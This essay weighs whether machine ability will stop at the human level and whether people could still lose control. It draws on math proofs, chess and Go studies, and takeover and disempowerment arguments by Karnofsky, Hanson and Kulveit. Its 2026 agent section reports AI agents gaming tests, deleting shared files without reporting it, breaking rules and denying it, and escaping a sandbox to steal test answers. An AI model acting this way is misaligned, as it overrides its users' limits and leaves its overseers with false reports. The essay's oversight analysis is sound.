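Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He changed his mind that autumn, and now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how fast AI improved at mathematics, where answers are easy to check. He thinks AI research is similar, because a company can measure whether a new method trains a better model without needing to understand why.

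One reader asked Patel whether he used AI in a real job. The reader had such a job and had seen nothing of the kind. Patel largely agreed about the present, saying that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he argued that a system good only at AI research could produce successors good at everything else.

Cindy Wu, another critic, objected that most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure. Turning a vague goal like "be a good assistant" into a score that a machine can't cheat is slow and expensive, and Patel had assumed that AI would do it. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also cited a study he had funded, which found that better data accounted for more of the progress between 2019 and 2026 in the first stage of training than better model designs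 did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate artificial text, which is ordinary AI research and needs no outside experts.

This is a good answer for the first stage of training, where the model's errors in predicting new text are hard to fake, but it is weaker for everything that comes later. Epoch's test had the kind of clear score that Patel recommends, and both models gamed it. If a company can't trust its automated researchers' results, people have to check them, and its research can't go much faster than the checking.

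Other forecasters expect less. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. He also wrote in March that it was hard to imagine language models taking another big step, though developments since then have cast doubt on that.

In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation, when machines would do all human work, is 2040. The two agreed that their difference was not huge and that either forecast was a reason to have a plan. Erdil, like Thorstad, is sceptical about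 speed, but he still expects full automation within the lifetime of most people now alive.

### A limit at the human level

Machines went straight past the best humans in Go and written persuasion, but they are still well behind in sample efficiency and learning on the job. If machine ability levelled off near the human level, we would instead expect progress to slow in one field after another as machines caught up with people. Machines may yet get stuck where they are behind, and continual learning is probably the most likely place. But that would leave them below the human level, because they would lack an ability that people have. Valiant claims that machines can acquire all the human abilities and will then find nothing fundamentally better, which nobody can test until machines have acquired them.

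Tests can create the appearance of a limit on machine ability. If human experts write the answers to a test, a machine that knows more than they do can't score above 100%, so its scores will flatten at about the experts' level even if it keeps improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve. In mathematics, tests needn't rely on experts' answers, because a computer can check a proof that no human expert could have written.

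## Whether people can learn what machines discover

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct without anyone learning why the theorem is true. Valiant's reassurance depends on people also being able to understand what machines discover. Machines may discover things faster than people do, but if human educability has no upper bound, people should be able to learn each discovery afterwards.

Both of his claims depend on people being able to learn what machines discover. If machines made discoveries that no person could ever learn, their ability would have no human-level limit in any useful sense. And if people can't understand a discovery, they can't judge for themselves what to do with it. Suppose a machine recommends adding a new compound to the water supply. If a health minister's advisers understand how the compound works, the minister can ask what it would do to pregnant women or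 to fish. Otherwise, the minister can only order a trial or trust the machine.

"Learning" a discovery can mean several things. One discovery a person might learn is that the first *n* odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

- *Checking*: A student runs a proof of this through a program, which finds no errors. She now knows that it is true, but nothing more.
- *Following it step by step*: She reads that if the sum so far is n², the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². She agrees with every step, but may still wonder why squares come into it.
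- *Understanding*: She pictures a square of n × n tiles. To make the next larger square, she adds tiles along two sides and one in the corner, which takes 2n + 1 tiles. Now she can go further by herself. Making a cube one layer larger takes 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must be 4³, or 64.

The minister's advisers need the last of these, because they have to answer questions that the machine's report didn't cover.

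### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, never explained its moves to anyone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted ideas from it and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They proceeded as follows:

1. They compared the continuations AlphaZero chose with ones it considered and rejected. They then looked for the simplest pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger all along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
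2. They used positions that illustrated each candidate to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. If it didn't learn to find the full version's moves in new positions, they dropped the candidate. This removed 97.6% of them.
3. They dropped another 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for those patterns as well as AlphaZero's games could. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates survived both filters.
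4. Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
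| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Their comments suggest that some of this improvement came from real understanding. In one position, AlphaZero put a bishop where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to a second square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the second square, which looks like the same plan one move sooner but doesn't draw the pawn forward. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, and without that weakness a queen sacrifice a few moves later would fail. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" and explained what was wrong with the pawn's new position.

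But the numbers are very small, and the fourth player's gain came from a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe no control group. Grandmasters who had studied unrelated AlphaZero positions might have improved too, if only by learning that the natural move was usually wrong in this test. The researchers made that comparison only with the AI student, which learned much less from random positions. One player found AlphaZero's move before the training, then missed it in a new puzzle on the same concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back a pawn.

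The filter matters even more for Valiant's argument, because the grandmasters saw only ideas that another learner had already picked up from examples. The experiment shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman machine knows, but leaves open how much of the rest they could learn.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Evidence on a much larger scale comes from Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the program's own best move. The move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so estimates of 52% and 55% gave a score of 97.

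The quality of human Go moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs came out in 2017. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points. Novel moves, the first in each game to depart from all earlier games, improved by about 1.1 points, which narrowed their deficit relative to other moves from about 0.6 points to about 0.1.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved only by memorising the program's moves. The players had evidently learned something more general, because the 60% or so of their moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a position that the players have never seen. Players also replied better when an opponent left the program's recommended line.

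Professionals got better, but they didn't catch up with the machines. The study used KataGo to grade their play, so "better" partly means "more like KataGo". It also had no comparison group, so other changes in professional Go around 2016 are hard to rule out, though AI is the obvious explanation for a sudden rise after 66 flat years. The study covers only the first 60 moves, because players seem to learn from AI mainly in the early part of the game.

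Learning something can take far less work than discovering it. Kellin Pelrine could learn his Go trick without playing the million games that a program needed to find it. Aaronson, in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, estimated that finding a short proof by the mathematician Hao Huang was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than fully understanding it. If the ratio were 100,000, people could learn in under three hours what had taken them 30 years to find. A machine that made such discoveries 1,000 times as fast would produce one every 11 days, and people could easily keep up.

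### How well people understand the mathematics of 2026

AI's mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test, because some of them don't have short proofs.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another map of the same kind undoes it by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, if a map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo it.

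Checking a counterexample only requires calculating its determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code that do this, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof checker on the day of the announcement. A day later the mathematician Terence Tao published an explanation, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. However, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, could explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers that multiply them.

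On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* grows roughly no faster than √x. Below ten billion, for instance, the estimate is off by about 3,100, while √x is 100,000. The weaker form replaces √x with *x* raised to some fixed power less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through the proof within two weeks. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

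The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture says, roughly, that on most inputs a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question by reading exponentially less data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that two mathematicians withdrew a proof in 2019 because of an apparently fatal flaw. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an AI research system. Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof checker Lean had verified the proof and that human experts had also gone through and understood it.

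Lean is a programming language for proofs. Its small central program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for people to read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checks did not require anyone to understand the argument. The communities confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and that it proves exactly this statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

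McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that he was joking and that the real figure was about 60,000. A mathematician would need over 16 years to absorb that many at ten pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics.

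People do have an outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a reading project, divides the argument into 14 components. The hypothesis is that a certain function equals zero only on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The proof first shows that certain sums over primes stay below a ceiling throughout long stretches of numbers, and nearly all the difficulty is in this step. A zero to the right of the line would contradict that ceiling, and zeros come in mirror-image pairs, so there can't be any to the left either.

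| Result in 2026 | Has anyone checked it? | Have people followed it? | Do people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Yes, the same day | Yes, easily | Largely, but not its coefficients |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Yes, experts did | Yes, within two weeks | Increasingly, as a new combination of known ideas |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Yes, in Lean | Yes, experts have | Yes, experts do |
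| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, in Lean within a day | Not from beginning to end | Only in outline |

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Whether or not Alpöge's code counts as a proof, people now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that this is much less than mathematicians wanted. The article's introduction goes too far in saying that AI proofs have given people no insight, since the middle two rows of the table are counterexamples.

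### What the Fields medallists want

Two months before the Riemann proof, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accepted that AI could solve major problems, but wrote that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

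A solution used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people needed that insight to find one. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the argument in talks and discussions, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will overwhelm this process. In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao suggested that mathematicians respond by giving less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

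In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that mathematics gets its value from understanding. But he points out that some human proofs are already more than any one person can absorb. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages by many authors. Nguyen says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces, and he doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

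### Capacity, time and numbers of people

So far there is little sign that people lack the capacity to understand what machines have found. The neuroscientist Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that even the Riemann proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, though many people had expected it to. Alpöge thinks most of the proof's length will turn out to be unnecessary.

Some theorems, however, must be out of reach in practice. In any formal system that includes arithmetic, there are short theorems whose shortest proofs are enormously long. Otherwise a computer could calculate a limit on how long a statement's shortest proof could be, then find out whether the statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no computer can determine this for every statement. If a machine found one of these long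 proofs, people could check it by machine but could never read it. Nobody knows whether any theorem that matters to people has only proofs this long, and a new concept can sometimes make a long proof short.

The shortage of qualified people is a more immediate constraint. Sixty mathematicians could read the Riemann proof in 100 days if each took 1,000 pages, but each would then know only a sixtieth of it. The quasi-Riemann proof got the attention of leading experts because it was the most important of OpenAI's 377 results. One team spending two weeks on each of the others would need more than 14 years. AI could also reduce the supply of experts, because students learn to do research partly by working on problems that machines can now solve for them.

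Time is the biggest problem for Valiant's argument. Suppose machines make discoveries at a steady rate and people learn them in order at half that rate. After ten years people would have reached the discoveries of year five, and after twenty years those of year ten. They would eventually understand every discovery, as universal educability implies, but they would fall further behind every year. They could skip the unimportant discoveries, but they would have to identify them before understanding them, and would probably rely on a machine to do that.

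Machines can help people catch up. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and one expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after the draft went online, several readers had used AI models to identify problems in it.

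But an explanation from a machine may not describe what the machine did. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about another of OpenAI's results, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean proof, and the paper shows that the two don't correspond. Anyone who studied the written proof therefore learned a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

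### When understanding comes late

In pure mathematics, a delay in understanding does little harm. The primes will not change if people need ten years to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Late understanding can also help people keep control in other fields, provided that they wait for it before they act or can undo what they did.

Sometimes people can check a machine's work instead of understanding it. Engineers might let a machine write the software for a canal lock if a proof checker confirmed that the software could never open both gates at once. They would need to understand that requirement, but not the program. This works because the requirement is short and exact. Nobody can define "a fair tax system" or "a good upbringing" in a formal language like Lean, so for decisions like these people need to understand what the machine proposes.

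A bank's machines might redesign its lending rules every month, while its staff need a year to understand each design. The staff may be able to learn, but by the time they find that a design treats some borrowers unfairly, the bank will have changed its rules a dozen times and made a year's worth of loans. The staff could keep control by delaying new designs until they catch up. Whether the bank allows that will depend more on whether its competitors also wait than on how well its staff can learn.

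## Whether machines no abler than people could still take control

The staff of that bank could learn everything its machines had learned and still lose control of its lending. Even if Valiant is right about the limit, and no machine ever understands anything that an able person couldn't, machines could still be fast, cheap and easy to copy, because the definition of educability doesn't rule out any of these.

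### Three hundred million remote workers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that machines like these could defeat all of humanity. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he considers only whether they would succeed, not why they would try. He assumes that they have no bodies or exceptional intelligence, and that each can do what a person could do working remotely from a computer.

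His argument starts from the fact that an AI system costs far more to train than to run, much as Windows cost Microsoft a fortune to develop but runs on a cheap laptop. When the training is over, the company still has the computers. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Cotra. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. With as much computation as it used for training, the company could run copies for a total of

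10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

That is about 317 million years, so the company could run 317 million copies for a year each.

This is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and more than 100 times the American armed forces, including reserves. It is only about 6% of the world's working-age population, but the copies would work all 168 hours of the week, so they would do as much work as 1.3 billion people on 40-hour weeks. If a copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would still be 32 million of them, a very large organisation. The number could also grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computation.

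Copying a program also avoids the years it takes to train a person. Clark began his speech to the IMF by listing his credentials, which included "There is one of me" and almost 40 years of experience. If he were a program, his employer could have made a thousand equally experienced copies of him within a day.

The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. If the hardware allowed it, the same computers could run 317,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed, and each would do a thousand years of work in a year. That would suit a long investigation that can't be divided among colleagues.

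Coordination matters more than speed or numbers, and it is the weakest part of the argument, because Karnofsky simply assumes that the machines work together against people. Numbers alone don't give a group power. Around 1900, about a thousand British civil servants governed some 300 million Indians, with an army of mostly Indian soldiers. The Indians were no less able than the British, but they had no common organisation, and many had reasons to cooperate with their rulers. Similarly, 317 million copies working for different owners on different jobs might never act as a group.

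In the example, a small, well-organised group ruled a much larger one without being any abler, so people can't rely on equal ability to protect them. Copies of one program might also organise more easily than people, since they would tend to draw the same conclusions from the same information.

Karnofsky considers the reply that people would see trouble coming and switch off the servers. He expects warning signs, but revolutions have them too, and people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning. He also expects that companies would already have put AI systems to work throughout the economy because it is profitable, so switching them all off would do great damage. None of this makes an attack likely, but a limit on machine ability would not prevent one.

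### Minds copied from people

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines machines with exactly human-level ability. Someone scans a human brain in enough detail to run a model of it on a computer. The resulting emulation, or "em", has the person's memories and thinks as the person did. Ems can learn whatever people can learn, and by the same processes, so they meet both of the conditions that reassure Valiant.

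Hanson predicts in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that all biological humans would quickly have to retire anyway. A typical em, or emulated human mind, would run at 1,000 times human speed. Most ems would be copies of the best few hundred people, and would last only a few hours before they ended or retired. They would gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

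The economics website Econlib explains why wages would fall to about the cost of the computer hardware an em needs. Suppose an accountant's work sells for £30 an hour and an em accountant costs £1 an hour to run. Every extra copy earns its owner £29 an hour, so owners keep making copies until competition has pushed the price of accountancy down to about £1 an hour, which is too little for a human accountant to live on.

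Hanson still expects humans to be rich as a group and to get richer fast, so the economist Bryan Caplan finds the scenario comforting. In a reply in Econlib (2016), he argues that ems would "dominate" people no more than ordinary workers dominate their employer's shareholders.

But shareholders have power over workers only because courts, police and managers respect their property, and in Hanson's world ems could do those jobs too. The owners would also struggle to keep up, because ems running at the typical speed would live through 19 years in one human week. People who owned nothing when the ems arrived would have no wages and no shares.

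*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites England's landed aristocracy as a warning about relying on property. The aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many stayed rich, though, so the example fits a loss of influence better than a catastrophe.

Hanson's book works better as a thought experiment than as a forecast of how human-level machines would arrive, because today's leading AI systems don't come from brain scans. Ems by definition have human-level ability and work by familiar processes, yet people in the book still lose their economic place. That doesn't settle whether they would also lose their say in government, since retired people can vote without working.

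### Losing influence without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes would not protect people for long. They think people influence large systems in two ways. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other, which is easy to overlook because it has always been there, is that economies, cultures and states have needed people to run.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work instead, the money goes elsewhere, and businesses will produce what its new owners want. Companies would find it hard to hold back, since a firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Employers also pay taxes on workers and must follow safety rules for them,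 while few such taxes or rules apply to AI. As people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, the machines become more necessary.

This could happen without people becoming poorer. Suppose the part of the economy that serves people grows by 2% a year, while the part that serves only AI systems and their operations starts at 1% of the total and grows by 20% a year.

| Year | People's income, compared with today | Share of the economy that serves people |
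|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 28 | 1.7 times | 50% |
| 57 | 3.1 times | 1% |

In year 57, people are three times as rich as at the start but have almost no influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It could become *absolute* if AI operations outbid people for land and energy, making even necessities hard to afford.

Ideas and habits have always needed people to spread them. Some harmful ones have lasted a long time, but those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If machines write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could survive without people.

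A small example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, and those posts ended up in the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but nobody had chosen to spread Sydney to other companies' models.

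States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Governments that depend on citizens' work have reasons to educate them and listen to them. Governments funded by oil revenue depend on their citizens less, and are often less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers might also become less responsive. It might also replace human police and soldiers with machines, and so lose an old check on its power, since human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

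One system may not be able to make up for the failures of another. For instance, a government could tax AI profits and give everyone an income. That would replace lost wages, but people who once paid for the government would then depend on it for their living, which would give it more power over them.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe machines that outdo people at nearly everything, but people could lose power in the way they describe even if machine ability levelled off at the human level. This is because an employer will replace a worker with a machine that is no better if it costs a tenth as much.

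The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out meaningful opposition. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. He also points out that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before the AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

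Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into machine control is unlikely, and he expects major conflict. But conflict doesn't guarantee that people would win. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolts often succeed because soldiers change sides. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the mechanism, these forms of resistance get weaker as machines take over more of the work, so they have the best chance early on.

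### Keeping people at the controls

Valiant answers that machines get control only if people give it to them. Narayanan gives a fuller version of this reply in a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology. He compares future office workers to crane operators, who decide what to lift and where to put it while the crane does the lifting. In software engineering, writing code may never have been more than a third of the work. The rest is finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the finished product, and AI hasn't shortened either task.

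Narayanan also thinks institutions slow the adoption of AI. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to rearrange their factories and change how they hired and trained people. He expects organisations to take decades to adapt to AI as well.

Unreliability has also held AI back. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy handles the same 70% of tasks every time, a company can safely give it those tasks. But if it fails at any task 30% of the time, someone has to check everything it does. Unreliability therefore gives companies a good reason to keep people involved, but that reason will disappear if agents become reliable.

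Narayanan doesn't claim that people will stay in charge automatically. He says a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be "already dystopian", even if those systems did exactly what people intended. He thinks people can avoid this future through policy and politics, but admits that it will be hard. He and Kulveit have much the same fear, but Narayanan is more hopeful about preventing it.

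In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can have very capable AI without putting a single agent in charge. They could instead use a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating documents, designing bridges or developing new services. A translation service can be better than any human translator without having goals beyond translation.

Drexler also answers the argument from competition, by separating tactics from strategy. A missile defence system has to react faster than a person can, so armed forces will let machines control it. Strategy can be made more slowly. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for retaliation within minutes. If a machine can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose between them without losing much time. So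 Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because giving it up would bring them growing risks and little benefit.

This is a good reply to the claim that competition *forces* governments and companies to hand over their largest decisions. It is less convincing about small decisions, because they add up. A bank's directors may set its strategy, but if machines decide a million loan applications a year, the machines have a lot of influence over who can buy a house. People who choose between options also depend on whoever drew them up. Drexler would have other AI systems criticise each proposal, but he accepts that competition may favour systems that make their advice too appealing. A collection of services could also put people out of work as thoroughly as a single agent could, so his model does not answer the economic part of Kulveit's argument.

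Drexler also argues, against Karnofsky, that an army of machines gives its side a decisive advantage only if the other side has nothing similar, and that people could prepare by using capable AI to plan and run their defences. Karnofsky doubts this would help if the defending machines joined the attackers. So a great deal depends on whether people can trust the machines that work for them.

### How AI agents behaved in 2026

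The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show that people already delegate a lot of work to these machines. Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years, according to Clark. These companies are unusually keen on AI, so most employers are probably far behind them. But their experience shows that large-scale delegation needn't take decades once agents are useful enough.

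In December, the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks. A cheating agent gets a good score, or appears to finish its task, without doing what the user wanted. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the researchers used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

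The figures below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
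| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Encouragingly, some of the most capable models had the lowest cheating rates, so cheating doesn't simply increase with ability. But the rates vary so much that a customer who switched from one Google model to another could get an agent that cheats nearly eight times as often. Even at a rate as low as 0.8%, Karnofsky's 317 million copies would cheat about 2.5 million times a day if each did one task a day. Those would be separate shortcuts, however, rather than a joint attempt to take control.

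Cheating by agents is also hard to detect. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that it had tested on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five broke the rules at least once. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 tests. The institute calls these figures lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models wouldn't admit to cheating when the researchers asked.

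The institute warned against reading human motives into the behaviour, which it thought depended heavily on how a company trains its models. But an owner who can't tell whether an agent followed the rules has a problem whatever the agent's motives are.

Agents misbehave outside tests as well. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints from users. An AI system categorized them and rated about 79% as causing no damage or only a minor loss and 3.4% as severe. Neither collection shows how common such behaviour is, because no one knows how many tasks went well.

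In a more serious incident in July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to InternetUA. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, because several agents acted together against their owner's wishes. But they were only trying to get a better test score, and people discovered what they had done.

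The main reason for concern is in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An August study by Anthropic supports this. According to InternetUA's summary, models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways.

### Tests and audits

If an agent's conduct depends on its training, companies can test for bad conduct and retrain or withhold a model that fails. For example, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

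The company found a fault before release and gave up a valuable product because of it, which fits Valiant's comparison with drug testing well. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and then had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests.

The same events also show why people worry. OpenAI, a leading company, had built a capable model that deceived people more, and found this out only by testing it afterwards. No regulator made OpenAI hold the model back, so a company with lower standards or less money could have released a model like it. Unlike a drug, which can harm only the people who take it, an AI model might do damage inside the company that built it, before anyone decides whether to sell it.

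Tests also can't cover every situation a model will encounter. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that has learned from examples to be honest about software may not be honest about money. Situations in which a model could take a lot of power are especially hard to cover, because nobody can safely create a real one for practice.

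Governments have begun to ask for outside checks. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

This is an improvement on companies auditing themselves, and the agreement includes the developers of several models that did badly in Gray Swan's tests. But it is voluntary, and each company will hire its own auditor. It also leaves out developers in other countries. Some of the worst performers were models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot that anyone can download and run, and an audit in America won't change how people use those.

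### What it would take to withhold control

For a single company, refusing to give machines control has a price. Suppose that a company would gain *g* a year by letting machines make decisions that the law reserves for people. If inspectors catch a company that does this with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*, then obeying the law pays only when

pF > g.

If a delivery company could save £10 million a year by dropping human approval of its contracts, and inspectors catch one offender in five, the penalty has to be more than £50 million to deter the company. If cheaper machines double the saving, either the penalty or the share of offenders caught has to double too. Kulveit and colleagues say more generally that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

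A human-level limit would help a little, because machines couldn't keep making better decisions and so keep raising the gain from handing decisions over to them. But that gain could still rise as machines made decisions faster and more cheaply.

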